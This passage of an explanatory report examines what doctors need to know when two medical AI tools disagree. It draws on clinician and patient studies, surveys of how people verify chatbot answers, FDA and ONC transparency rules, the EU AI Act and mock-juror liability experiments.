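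Many of the clinicians consulted the AI only after making up their own minds, and mainly for reassurance. "I quite like it when AI agrees with me", one melanographer said. Deciding first keeps a clinician's judgment independent of the AI's output, but if she looks only for reassurance, she may be falsely reassured when the AI makes the same mistake she did.

Small interview studies can show which questions clinicians ask, but not how many ask them. Partridge and colleagues also recruited through their own professional contacts, who may be unusually interested in AI. The clinicians they interviewed were thinking about one tool at a time, not choosing between two.

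### How people say they check chatbots

The information people ask for matters less if they don't use it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

True checking rates are probably lower. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on a chatbot's summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users verified it regularly. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. These comparisons are loose, because people have less reason to check trivia than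 advice they will act on, and because "verify" can mean anything from reading a source to rereading the answer.

Participants who checked answers selectively often had sensible rules. One participant checked more when a mistake would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical. Judging by whether an answer seems logical misses plausible mistakes, which a disagreement between two chatbots can reveal.

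When Ryser and colleagues asked participants what would help, 20% suggested that chatbots consistently cite sources, and several wanted a confidence score. Sources are likely to help more, if people open them, because one chatbot's score may not mean the same as another's.

### When patients see the disagreement

A doctor may also have to explain a conflict to the patient. For *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan to screen for lung cancer. Each saw one of four sets of results. The cautious advice was to repeat the scan in six months because the risk of cancer was only 1% to 2%. The more aggressive advice was to have further tests at once because the risk was 5% to 15%.

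| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Agreement with radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the radiologist's option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat scan in six months | None | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Repeat scan in six months | Repeat scan in six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Immediate tests | Repeat scan in six months | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Repeat scan in six months | Immediate tests | 4.01 | 47.9% |

The radiologist lost support only when the AI recommended more testing. In that case, participants also rated the radiologist as a worse provider and were less willing to recommend them to family and friends. The radiologist's findings and advice were the same as in the version without AI, so they can't explain the difference.

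Madanay and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may face no such penalty for recommending more testing than the AI, but this is less certain because no group saw a radiologist recommend immediate tests without any AI. If people like a radiologist who recommends more tests, that preference could have offset any penalty for contradicting the AI. The participants who wanted more tests weren't necessarily deferring to a machine, since they had learned that a second reader had reported a larger growth and a higher risk. The results also included no track record for the AI that might have led them to discount its reading.

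*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes the Shared CAIRE project, in which NHS clinicians in diabetes care and obstetrics used a mock AI tool in simulated consultations with actors playing patients. Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen if the clinician and the AI disagreed. One clinician who disagreed with the tool felt bewildered, and was also less confident in the next consultation. Lawton and colleagues recommend letting clinicians decide whether to tell patients that they used AI, partly because a disagreement could worry the patient.

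Patients differ in how much they want to know about the use of AI in their care. Koshmanova and colleagues surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer and interviewed 16 patients. One interviewee said he wouldn't ask a plumber what tools he used, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. In the survey, 12 of the 51 men weren't sure whether AI had played any part in their diagnosis. Some physicians in the study feared that mentioning AI would confuse patients or lead to unnecessary treatment.

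It seems right to let clinicians decide whether to tell a patient that two tools conflict when the conflict can't affect what happens next. If both tools' figures support a biopsy, the patient loses little by not hearing that they differ. But if one tool's figure supports surgery and the other's supports leaving the growth alone, the choice depends partly on how she values the possible outcomes. The doctor should then tell her about the disagreement and what is known about each tool's accuracy.

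### What US developers must disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

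- the intended users and patients
- the information the software needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the software works and the data behind it
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely
- anything missing or unexpected in this patient's data

This comes close to what the clinicians in the interviews wanted, and a doctor could sometimes tell from the last item that a case is outside the tool's scope. But the guidance isn't binding, and the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Tools A and B analyse scans, so they remain devices, which the FDA oversees under other rules.

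Two tools that help with the same scan can be regulated differently. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a suggested diagnosis for a clinician to review. If the software also analyses the image, FDA regulates it as a device. A doctor comparing the two tools could therefore receive different kinds of information about each.

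The exemption also doesn't cover software for time-critical decisions, because clinicians wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify either. FDA treats it as a device under existing policies, so the guidance gives a patient with two conflicting answers no right to review the basis for either.

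A developer could follow every recommendation and still might not provide enough information to settle a conflict. The FDA doesn't ask developers to report how often predictions at each stated probability have proved right, or to test their tools on a common set of cases. Tool A's developer could describe a study with good overall accuracy without revealing that only 12 of the 20 growths rated at 95% were malignant.

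A separate US rule has required more detail about predictive tools in certified electronic health record software. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* says the government wanted clinical users to have "a consistent, baseline set of information". Certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users since January 2025, covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) says the requirement applies to tools that developers supply as part of certified software. A scan-reading tool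 that a hospital buys separately could fall outside it.

This was the better of the two US measures for comparing tools, because developers had to address the same list of topics. But Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes the requirement. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The requirement therefore still applied in early December 2026 but was due to end within weeks. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the source attributes.

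Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the agency justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That argument has some force, because a list of 31 items doesn't help doctors who never open it. But hospitals can read the list for their doctors, and shortening it would have reduced the burden without making hospitals depend on what developers choose to disclose.

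### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates developers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under Article 13, the developer must give the hospital instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of patients and describe the training and test data.

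Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard its output. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and monitor the system. The hospital must also tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems in decisions about them. That duty applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not diagnostic devices in general.

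None of this applied to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

Unlike FDA's guidance, these duties will be binding, and they will cover tools that read scans. They should help a hospital compare products before buying them, but the three articles don't set a common accuracy measure or test sample. If one developer reported an AUROC from specialist centres and another reported sensitivity from a screening programme, a doctor couldn't tell from those figures which tool to believe about her patient.

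### Who is liable

In Britain, a clinician is likely to be liable for harm to a patient whether she followed the AI or rejected it, according to Lawton and colleagues. They call these clinicians "liability sinks" because they absorb liability for choices that developers made. Courts generally ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did. If a patient came to harm after she rejected the AI's recommendation, a lawyer would ask her why she rejected it.

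If she followed it, she would struggle to shift any blame to the developer. British product liability law dates from 1987 and is hard to apply to AI. The EU has updated its law to cover software explicitly, but the change applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it doesn't apply in Britain.

The clinicians in the simulations expected to be blamed, and several answered "Me" when asked who would be liable. In Belgium, a radiologist told Koshmanova and colleagues that AI wasn't worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and take responsibility for it. The doctors in Singapore were less worried, largely because a radiologist still read every X-ray. One said that without the radiologists, family doctors would have all the responsibility, which would be "quite unfair".

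Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools give clinicians information but not recommendations until product liability law changes. The clinicians in the simulations generally preferred this too, mostly because a flat recommendation didn't account for the patient's preferences and made difficult decisions look simple. But this restriction wouldn't protect a doctor using Tools A and B. Both give only a probability, which counts as information, and a lawyer could still ask why she ignored a 95% chance of cancer. An organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims set up the project's funder, the MPS Foundation, which is a reason to examine the legal recommendations carefully, but not to dismiss them.

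A further recommendation, from Lawton and colleagues, would help more when tools conflict. Developers would tell clinicians what a tool is for, where they tested it, the limits of its training data and its decision thresholds. Different thresholds explained most of the disagreement between the two knee X-ray tools, so a doctor who knew the thresholds could tell whether two tools had read a scan differently or only applied different thresholds.

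Experiments on mock jurors give some idea of how a court might respond. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Following an AI's advice may therefore carry less legal risk than many doctors fear.

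*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to the conflict between two tools. US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% if an AI system had detected the bleed, and was 50% if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had detected the bleed but participants also learned how often its alarms were false, 49% sided with the patient. In a second scenario, about a missed lung cancer, participants were again more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had contradicted the AI, but information about false alarms made no significant difference.

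Real jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But the brain-bleed result suggests that the information a doctor needs to weigh an AI output can also help her defend her decision. When Tools A and B disagree, any decision she makes will go against one of them. If she leaves the growth alone and it proves malignant, the patient's lawyer can point to Tool A's 95%. A note in the file that only 12 of 20 such growths were malignant, together with Tool B's record, would explain her decision far better than appealing to clinical judgement.

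Fear of liability could also lead doctors to follow whichever tool gives the more alarming answer. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this among radiologists in their experiment, but those radiologists faced no risk of being sued.

### What a doctor needs and where to get it

The hardest information to get is how each tool performs when the two disagree. Neither developer has to test its product against the other's, so a hospital that uses both would usually have to run them on the same past cases itself.

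| What the doctor needs to know | Who can supply it | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the tool's stated figure has proved right, and in how many cases | The developer, or a hospital that keeps records | None of these rules requires results for each stated figure |
| The base rate in the test sample and in her clinic | The validation study for the sample, hospital records for the clinic | She may have to work out the first from other published figures |
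| The reference standard | The validation study | A summary of accuracy may leave it out |
| How similar the test patients were to hers | The developer, under FDA's guidance for exempt software, the source attributes until they lapse, and later the EU AI Act | FDA's guidance isn't binding, and the EU's duties don't yet apply to devices |
| Signs that this patient is outside the tool's scope | The tool, if it reports missing or unexpected data | A tool can fail on an unusual case without any warning |
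| How often each tool is right when the two disagree | A hospital that runs both on the same cases | No developer has to test against a rival |
| The findings or sources behind this answer | The tool or chatbot, if it shows them | Some tools give only a figure, and some chatbots invent sources |
| The decision threshold | The doctor and the patient together | The tools' records can't show how this patient values the outcomes |
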